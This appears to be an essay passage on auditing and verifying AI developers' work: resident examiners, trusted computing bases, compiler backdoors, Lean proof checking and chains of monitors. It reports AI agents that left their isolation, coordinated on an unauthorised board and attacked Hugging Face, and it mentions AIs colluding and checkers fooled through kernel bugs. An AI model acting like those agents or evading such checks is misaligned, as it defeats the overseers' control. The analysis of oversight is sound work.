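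*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) also proposes resident examiners. Government agencies would first match required safeguards to each level of a hazard scale like the one for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and review the safeguards during model development. The proposal cites bank supervision and nuclear power plants as examples, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories.

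An examiner who is always in the building can pick any decision to check on any day, which makes random and surprise audits much easier. But the examiners would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. They could ask who approved the tests for bioweapons knowledge, but they would probably have no reason to look at the guidelines for rating ordinary answers, or at a reward signal that taught a chatbot to flatter people.

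### Six days at OpenAI

The most revealing outside investigation of an AI developer so far came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR took no payment.

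OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. METR (2026) says the company invited the investigators back in early August, after their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and again in mid-August, after their second report noted that the data was incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which METR says greatly strengthened the report.

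Outside auditors can calculate the chance that they missed a problem only if they draw their sample from all the transcripts, not from a set the company supplies. There is no sign that OpenAI selected transcripts to look better, and it deserves credit for widening access when the investigators asked awkward questions, but it was free to refuse. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

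The investigation was limited as an audit of human oversight because it concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Readers learn a good deal about the agents' reasoning, but much less about who approved the isolation of the test environment or who was responsible for noticing 70,000 messages.

### Secrecy, scarce auditors and paperwork

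Companies reasonably worry about showing auditors their secrets, since each auditor is one more person who could leak them. The OpenAI investigation suggests a partial answer. The investigators worked on site, and OpenAI could redact the report. The report states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers can tell whether the hidden material matters.

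Auditors need to keep secret only the list of items they will check. Secrecy about the standard itself is harder to defend. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the federal government's rules for reviewing frontier models were secret and that only big companies had read them. Outsiders who don't know the test learn very little from news that a model passed it.

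Qualified auditors are also scarce. The OpenAI investigation took three experts up to 18 working days in total, mostly to examine one week of one incident. The White House deadlines gave six companies four weeks to find auditors. If they all hire the same two or three firms, the whole industry will share those firms' blind spots. Companies could ease the shortage by having ordinary security auditors and accountants check access logs and guideline histories, and saving the specialists for rejudging items.

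The most serious objection to audits is that auditors tend to check paperwork, because that is what they can check. An auditor who visited OpenAI just before the sycophantic update of April 2025 would presumably have found that the company had run its tests, held its user trial and recorded a decision to launch.

Questionnaires can be useful, though they have the same weakness. When METR reviewed GPT-5, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. But people filling in a checklist can report only the problems they know about. Anthropic's staff, for example, did not know about the exposed reasoning, so they could not have reported it.

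Judging items again doesn't settle matters of taste, but the auditor can still check whether the company used the panel and cutoff it said it would.

Where there is a right answer, an auditor can avoid the blind spot by starting from known failures, as the Dutch mammography researchers did with cancers that were found later. A software company could trace every serious bug that customers report back to the people who approved the change and the guidelines they used. The auditor would not have to recognise a timing error in the code, because the crash would already have revealed it. This method is slow and finds only failures that somebody notices and reports, so it would work better for crashes than for flattery.

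## Reducing how many people must be trusted

Auditors look for failures among the people the company has to trust. A more radical approach is to organize the work so that the company has to trust fewer people.

### The trusted computing base

The idea comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to read or change data against a list of what each user may do. The monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to examine and test completely.

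The US Department of Defense built on this in its 1985 criteria for secure computers. *Orange Book Parts I and II* uses the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts of a system that enforce its security. Anything outside the base can misbehave without breaking that security. The base should be as simple as its job allows, because every extra piece of code makes it harder to be confident in the whole. When designers add security as an afterthought, the base ends up including most of the system.

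The trusted computing base includes people too. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson describes a security policy as something that people, hardware and software carry out together. Human approval often falls short of the three requirements, which are that a check is always invoked, can't be tampered with and can be examined thoroughly. Someone at xAI bypassed the review rule for Grok's prompt, so the check was not always invoked. A kidnapper can tamper with the check by threatening an approver. And nobody can examine the judgment of 20 reviewers as thoroughly as 20 pages of code.

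### An inventory for one code change

Suppose an AI system writes a code change, and a company claims that the change is safe, meaning that the program its customers end up running will not leak or corrupt their data. A person belongs on the list if their failure alone could make the claim false:

| Who | How one failure breaks the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 security lead who defines "safe" | Leaves out a kind of harm, so nobody looks for it |
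| 20 reviewers, any of whom can approve alone | Accepts a defective change |
| 3 administrators of the code store | Alters the code after approval |
| 4 build engineers | Adds something while turning the code into a program |
| 2 release engineers | Sends customers a different program |
| Outside makers of the compiler and code libraries | Put a fault or backdoor in tools that the company uses |

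The company employs 30 of these people. If each independently has a 1% chance of being corruptible, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is. The engineer who asked the AI for the change is not on the list, because a reviewer should catch that engineer's mistakes.

A group whose members fail for the same reason should stay on the list as one entry. If the company starts requiring two approvals, no single reviewer can let a bad change through, so all 20 seem to drop off the list. But most of them share a blind spot for timing errors, so two reviewers will both miss one 67% of the time.

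### Tests, logs and repeatable builds

When automated tests provoke a fault, the company doesn't have to trust reviewers to catch it, but it does have to trust the people who wrote the tests. This is usually an improvement, because a test is short and the company can run it on every later change. But a test covers only the cases that somebody tried. If a timing error appears in one run out of 10,000, a test that runs the program 100 times has about a 1% chance of exposing it.

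A tamper-evident log lets people outside the company detect when an administrator has rewritten an old entry. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. An administrator who rewrites an old entry would have to change every fingerprint after it, so the latest one would no longer match a copy kept outside the company. Administrators can still force a change through, but an outsider who keeps copies and compares them will see it.

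Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust build engineers. Programmers remove sources of variation, such as timestamps, until the same source code always produces the same program, byte for byte. Two organisations can then build the program separately and compare the results, so one dishonest engineer acting alone could no longer add something unnoticed. If both organisations use the same compiler, though, they must still trust whoever made it.

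### A backdoor that the source code does not show

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how bad that dependence could be in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program, and programmers normally use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson described adding two tricks to a compiler's source code. When the compiler compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it would make that program accept a secret password. When it compiled a compiler, it would insert both tricks.

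After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete the tricks from the source code. The installed compiler will put them back whenever anyone compiles the clean source, so no number of people reading the source code will find them.

David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling, and set it out fully in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated maker:

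1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source code prescribes, though its bytes will differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates code in its own way.
2. Compile the same source code again, using the result of the first step. Two programs that behave identically should produce identical output, so this result should match the suspect compiler byte for byte.

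If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's tricks, the second compiler is unlikely to insert them, so the results should differ. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate attack.

The second compiler can have bugs, or even a backdoor of its own, as long as it does not insert the same tricks when compiling this particular source code. The method also assumes that compilation is repeatable, that the suspect compiler was built from this source code in a known way, and that the computer comparing the results can be trusted. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a stray timestamp.

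A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read that code, because the comparison won't catch an honest mistake in it. Diversity works well here because two correct compilations must agree exactly, so corruption in one of them shows up as a difference. Human review gives no such guarantee, even when two reviewers approve a change.

### Machine-checked proofs

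In a machine-checked proof, someone writes a precise statement about a program, such as "no input makes it crash", and a proof checker verifies every step of an argument that the statement is true. Because a proof covers every input in the statement, while tests try only some, a proof can rule out mistakes that reviewers would not recognise. In the running example, a proof that no ordering of events causes a timing error would cut the number of defects that one reviewer misses from ten to 1.8, a far bigger improvement than adding a second reviewer. But if the statement assumes that only one program runs at a time, the proof does not cover timing errors, and the reviewer still misses ten defects.

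AI has greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, and they rely on a model of the processor and operating system. A library proved secure in this way can still return wrong answers.

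Proving properties of compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler's makers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for working directly on the compiled program.

### What people still had to check in October 2026

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates what is left for people to do. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-made refutation, an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Both came with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.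 The public record of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) lists human understanding of the text as "some parts", but readers could still rely on the steps because Lean had checked them.

They still had to check the formal statement. Lean confirms that the steps lead to the theorem in the file, but not that the paper makes the same claim. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker result than its paper. In the paper, the exponent is proportional to

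n × log log n / √(log n)

and in the Lean file, log log n is squared. Both versions refute the hypothesis, because the exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero in each. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found it correct for the weaker result. He also calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's paper simply tries every setting on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Anyone who took "faster algorithm" to mean faster software would be wrong, even though the proof is right.

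Definitions needed checking too. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. An independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, pointed out the gap the same day and reported machine checks that closed it on 6 November. He said it "remains a reading, not a theorem" whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one.

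Anthropic had AI models compare the Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. Using the same models to write and review hardly matters for the individual steps, since Lean rejects any wrong step, but copies of one model may well misread a definition in the same way when comparing the proofs. Anthropic kept the statement file short so that a person could check it. A volunteer has since read both companies' statements by hand, but did not compare them with the papers.

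This is still far less work than checking a proof line by line. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader has 12 formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. The reader also doesn't have to be someone the company chose. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says of another AI result that anyone can run the checker without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. But the reader needs to know Lean. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) warns that a mistake in ordinary code may be a tolerable bug, while a contradictory definition makes everything wrong. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof of any theorem.

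Two people from different backgrounds could each write the formal statement without talking to each other, then have Lean prove the two versions equivalent. This would expose a slip by either, though not a misunderstanding they shared.

### When the checker is wrong

The last thing that must be trusted is the proof checker. Lean has a deliberately small kernel that makes the final decision. Lean (2026) also lists several independently written kernels. A disagreement between two of them can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone.

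In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. The release notes in Lean's language reference explain that the proof exploited one bug in Lean's kernel and a different one in Nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum user, skybrian, quotes Lean's developers as saying they released a fix within an hour of receiving a report.

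Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but an attacker can look for a separate flaw in each. Wheeler's method has the same weakness if the attacker can corrupt both compilers. Choosing the second checker only after the proof is public would make the checkers harder to fool, because the attacker would not know which one to target.

Bugs outside the kernel matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in a function for cutting up text. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes tests of a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. The tests found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs had assumed was sound.

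### Outputs with no formal specification

A proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved, and for many AI outputs nobody can write one. Even ordinary software has this problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about programs that break implicit rules for how they should work. For example, an online shop might apply a discount twice without crashing. A machine can prove that the shop never does this only after someone has written down that each order gets one discount.

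"Do not flatter the user" is much harder to specify precisely. A company could prove that a chatbot never praises the user in its first sentence, but the chatbot might still do so in the second. The company could instead train a classifier on raters' judgments of flattery and prove that every reply scores below some limit. But the raters would then again be among the people who must be trusted, and the classifier could learn any mistakes they share.

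Proofs can still enforce rules about the process. A company could prove that its systems never release a model without two signatures, though this would not show that the signatories judged the model well. It could also prove that the program grading a model during training never receives the model's written reasoning, which would have prevented the error that Anthropic made several times.

### Fewer people with more power

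The drawback of trusting fewer people is that each of them can do more damage. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 50 of the 1,000 code changes, and a corrupt reviewer would ruin all 50. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the expected loss is ten changes. Now suppose proofs replace the reviewers, and one person with the same 1% chance writes the specification for all the changes. The expected loss is still ten changes. The chance of any loss falls from 18% to 1%, but the loss would be all 1,000 changes.

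Honest mistakes spread in the same way. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a system where people write one program that generates a specification for every task, so the human work stays the same however many tasks there are. An error in that program could affect every task. Few people may be able to check such work, since *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that it can be very hard to prove anything about even a correct formal model.

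These are good reasons to have several people check the specification. They have time to do this, because 20 pages that rarely change take much less reading than 1,000 code changes. They should have different specialisms, so that at least one is likely to notice if the specification omits timing errors.

The political version of the objection is more serious. If releasing a model takes the cooperation of 30 people, an executive who wants to release a dangerous one has to persuade or replace many of them, and any of them might refuse or warn the public. If three loyal people and some software are enough, releasing it is much easier. A company should therefore reduce the number of people who can break a safety claim without reducing the number who can see the evidence and object. All 30 could keep the right to read the specification, the log and the proofs, and to demand a written answer to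 an objection before release. This would slow some releases.

Three people are also easier to identify and threaten than 30. The Northern Bank robbers needed to coerce only two. But screening and protecting three people costs far less, and a company can spend some of the savings on spares so that work continues when a key holder reports a threat and steps aside.

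## Who checks the auditors

An auditor can be careless, mistaken or corrupt, so somebody ought to check the auditor. Some 1,900 years ago, the Roman poet Juvenal similarly complained that husbands could not trust the guards they put on their wives.

If nobody should rely on an overseer's judgment unless someone else checks it, then the checker also needs checking, because the checker is an overseer too. There are finitely many people, so the chain of checkers must either loop back to someone already in it or end with someone whom nobody checks, which breaks the rule.

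Machines can partly solve the problem of who checks the auditors, because some checks don't need a person to carry them out at the time. The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the example of car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by an unauthorised exit. Another example is Lean's proof checker, which verifies mathematical proofs automatically. Such devices reduce the number of people who must be trusted, but the people who build them must still be trusted.

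### Guards in a circle

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) suggested that a loop of guards might be good enough. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough for everyone to be watched. He added the condition that watching someone must actually make them truthful.

Most of the difficulty is in that condition. Each guard must be able to see what another is doing, recognise a fault, and report it to someone who will act. The guards must also not strike deals. An obvious deal is for guard 1 to overlook guard 3's laziness if guard 3 overlooks that guard 2 has stopped watching. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, raises this objection to the circle, since each monitor has some indirect control over their own monitor. Peer prediction,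 which pays raters according to one another's answers, is open to collusion for a similar reason.

Arranging the monitors in a line instead of a circle, with a new monitor at each step, does not remove the problem. Suppose a monitor earns $1,000 for exposing wrongdoing, and a false accusation has a 50% chance of coming to light. The fine for a false accusation must be at least $2,000, or inventing one is profitable. But a monitor facing a $2,000 fine would pay the next monitor almost that much to stay silent, so the next monitor must earn at least $2,000 for exposing the lie. That reward tempts the next monitor to lie as well, and preventing this takes a $4,000 fine. The amounts double at each step, so the eleventh monitor's reward is over $1 million.

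Strulovici proves that no limited budget can keep a chain of monitors honest if the monitors care only about their own payoffs, investigations sometimes fail, and neighbours in the chain can make deals. Real auditors also have consciences, and colleagues who might talk, so the theorem is better read as a warning than as a prediction. He adds that putting two or more monitors at each level may make collusion harder.

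Corruption between adjacent levels of oversight does happen. American companies hire accounting firms to audit them, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB. In *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), the SEC accused former PCAOB officials of leaking plans for inspections of the accounting firm KPMG, and former KPMG partners of using them to revise the paperwork for past audits. KPMG's inspection results for 2016 improved substantially. The group obtained the list of planned inspections again in 2017, but the SEC found that others at KPMG, who had no place in the official chain of inspection, discovered this and told the firm's leaders before anyone could change the files. KPMG later agreed to a $50 million penalty, which the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying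 $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

Having guards watch each other in a circle does even less to catch honest mistakes. If three guards each independently have an 82% chance of missing a timing error, all three will miss it 55% of the time, regardless of who watches whom.

### Evidence that survives checking

How well one checker can discipline another also depends on whether the evidence can run out. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, uses the example of an athlete who gives two blood samples, which two laboratories test in turn. Testing destroys the sample, so nobody can contradict the laboratory that tests the last one, and it can report whatever suits it. If it doesn't care about the truth, its report is worthless as a check on the other laboratory, which then has no reason to be honest either. Strulovici proves that the same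 thing happens with any fixed number of samples, even 1,000.

When evidence remains available after someone checks it, as a mathematical proof does, suitable payments can make even selfish checkers honest. Each checker gains if later findings support their report and loses if later findings contradict it, and the amounts depend on how surprising the report was.

An AI company therefore has another reason to keep records that others can re-examine, such as stored code, model outputs and dated versions of the guidelines. But nobody can repeat a tester's first impression of an unfamiliar model, and a secret test loses most of its value once the training team has seen the questions.

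A few honest people can keep others honest. Hurwicz called them "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to restrain others. He thought such people existed but were rare. In the blood example, if everyone believes that the last laboratory is honest, the other one can expect to be caught if it lies, even if the belief is false. An honest checker doesn't have this effect if nobody believes the checker is honest.

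Paying people when later findings support theirs can backfire if most checkers share a blind spot. Strulovici's scheme for reproducible evidence assumes that each finding is more likely to be right than wrong. Since 82% of reviewers miss a timing error, a reviewer who reports one will usually be contradicted by the next reviewer and lose money despite being right.

### Testing the checker

A more direct method is to give the checker a problem whose answer somebody already knows. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a shortage, he can invent one. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights, and to pay Bob only when his report matches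 what she did.

Suppose Bob values the effort of counting the till at $10, Ann takes money from it on one night in ten, and nothing else goes missing. She pays him $12 for correctly reporting that the till is right and $110 for correctly reporting a shortage. If Bob counts, he earns $21.80 a night on average, or $11.80 after subtracting the $10 for his effort. If he never counts, he earns an average of $10.80 by always reporting that all is well or $11 by always reporting a shortage, so he does slightly better by counting.

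Airport security staff face the same kind of test when their employer superimposes pictures of bombs on their X-ray screens. An AI company could slip a deliberately defective code change into the batch that an auditor is about to examine. The change would be a gold-standard item for the auditor rather than for the people the auditor checks, and it has the same limits. Rahman also concedes that the scheme fails if someone who knows about a staged lapse tips off the monitor.

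No one checks Ann, and Bob has to trust her to pay. This can work in a restaurant because Ann loses money when the till is short. But executives may lose very little if an auditor overlooks a reward signal that teaches a chatbot to flatter people.

### Choosing where the chain ends

A chain of checkers has to end somewhere, ideally with a party that is hard to corrupt and easy to replace. Hurwicz gives the example of an elected official who supervises corrupt inspectors. Voters have a reason to remove the official and the power to do it, so the official has a selfish reason to make the inspectors behave.

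The last party in the chain of oversight should be a group of people whom outsiders can observe and remove. Several people are harder to bribe or threaten than one. *Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) gives another reason for sharing power when nobody stands above the powerful. In their model, power sharing lets rulers commit to laws they would otherwise break, because more people benefit from the existing order and want to defend it. If the group still makes a bad decision, outsiders can notice it and remove the people responsible.

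| Final party | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Hears both sides in public and gives reasons | Usually acts after the harm, and only if someone sues |
| Regulator | Can inspect before a release | May depend on the industry for expertise |
| Company board | Can see confidential records and dismiss executives | Meets in private and may want the revenue |
| Public | Too numerous to bribe | Sees only what reaches it, and may like the fault |

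Khaitan (2023), in *A Fourth Branch of the State?*, argues that institutions that exist to guarantee a constitutional rule need enough expertise, independence from anyone with an interest in frustrating the rule, and accountability to bodies with an interest in upholding it. For AI, expertise and independence are hard to combine, because many of the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that make them.

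The public has often been the last check on AI developers, as with Grok's altered prompt and ChatGPT's goblins. But voters and customers are a poor check on faults they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, so it is also worth having a regulator or court that can act against a popular product.

### When another layer costs more than it catches

A company can also accept that some errors will remain and stop adding layers when the next one isn't worth its cost. If there are 100 errors and every layer catches 80% of those that reach it, three layers leave about one. If no layer can detect eight of the 100, and each layer catches 80% of the others, three layers leave about nine.

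| Layers of checking | Errors left if all are visible | Errors left if eight are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 8.03 |

If eight errors are invisible, at least eight will always remain. If a layer costs $9,000 and each error that escapes costs $2,000, the company should stop after two layers whether every error is visible or eight are invisible, because a third layer would save less than it costs. It would catch 3.2 errors and save $6,400 if every error were visible, or catch 2.9 and save about $5,900 if eight were invisible.

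The company could not easily tell from its records which case it was in. Three layers would find about 80, 16 and 3 errors if all the errors were visible, and 74, 15 and 3 if eight were not. In both cases, each layer finds about a fifth as many as the one before. A manager who projected the 74, 15 and 3 forward would estimate that there were originally 92 errors and that fewer than one was left, when nearly nine were.

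The rule of stopping when costs exceed savings therefore applies only to more checking of the same kind. A specialist who found six of the eight invisible errors, and nothing else, would save $12,000 and cost the same $9,000.

Gunther and Moore (2002), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, warned policymakers in *Auditing the Auditors* against restrictive measures that needlessly raise the cost of audits in ordinary circumstances. They said market forces had a successful record of disciplining ineffective auditors. Market discipline depends on customers who want accurate auditors, and the factories in Gujarat did not want them.

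### AI systems as auditors

An AI auditor could reread all 1,000 decisions in the running example instead of a sample of 50. If it recognised only half of the timing errors it read, it would find five of the ten on average. A human specialist who recognised 90% of them but had time to read only 50 decisions would find 0.45 on average.

An AI auditor may also catch errors that people miss. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, experts confirmed many errors that only GPT-5 had flagged. This advantage is smaller when AI audits AI, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. An auditor closely related to the model that wrote the code may therefore leave more errors undetected. AIs could also collude, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

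So people have to validate the AI auditor, and their own blind spots affect the result. Suppose it flags 20 of the changes that reviewers accepted, and eight contain timing errors while 12 are fine. It is right 40% of the time, which is very good for such rare defects. But the people checking its flags recognise only 18% of timing errors, so they will confirm one or two of the eight, conclude that it is right about 7% of the time, and may well switch it off.

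A better procedure is to make the AI auditor prove its point, for example by supplying a test that makes the program fail. Anyone can run the test repeatedly, even if they couldn't have spotted the error themselves. This doesn't work for a complaint that an answer is flattering, so people still have to read the answer and the auditor's reasons. An omission by whoever writes the AI auditor's instructions affects all 1,000 decisions, so changing those instructions should need a second approval.

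### Track records and comfort

All of these methods leave somebody whom others must trust, but some trust has better grounds. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon trusts guardians because of their role, saying it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. A track record gives better grounds if a person has made many judgments of the same kind and others have learned independently how they turned out. A radiologist can have such a record, because missed cancers often come to light later. An executive who has approved six AI releases without disaster has almost none, because even if each release had carried a 10% risk of disaster, all six would have gone well 53% of the time.

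Records can also mislead. Anyone who judged KPMG by its 2016 inspections would have thought that its audits had improved. A good reputation may also weaken a monitor's motive to keep earning it. In the model in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2023), concern for reputation motivates a monitor most when its reputation is middling. The regulator in the model therefore does better to release information about the monitor after random delays, or with some noise, than to disclose everything verifiably. The visibility that makes a final party accountable can thus also weaken its motivation.

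The best-known criticism of relying on audits is *The Audit Explosion*, a 1994 pamphlet by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Power argued that auditors can rarely redo the work, so they tend to examine an organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then learns to produce the records that auditors want, and the audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved.

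Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's release process is seriously flawed. An auditor who looks only at paperwork passes 98% of sound processes and 90% of flawed ones. After a clean report, the chance of a serious flaw is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

The clean report has lowered the risk that the process is flawed from 30% to 28%, and if managers respond by cutting back on testing, the company may be less safe than before. The same report from an auditor who redid some of the work and passed only 20% of flawed processes would have lowered the risk to about 8%.

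Power did not want to abolish audits. In The Independent, he accepted that public bodies and businesses tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight, but objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced "other kinds of accountability", including local and face-to-face ones. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledges the extraordinary success of Power's work but rejects his larger claim that auditing has reshaped society. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers his critics with a model in which the audit trail, the record that people leave for auditors to follow, itself shapes the organisation.

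An audit report would give less false comfort if it stated how many decisions the auditor re-judged, how many planted errors the auditor found, and which kinds of error nobody tested for. A clean report is also a bad reason to drop informal checks such as OpenAI's hands-on sessions, which are closer to the face-to-face accountability that Power wanted to keep.
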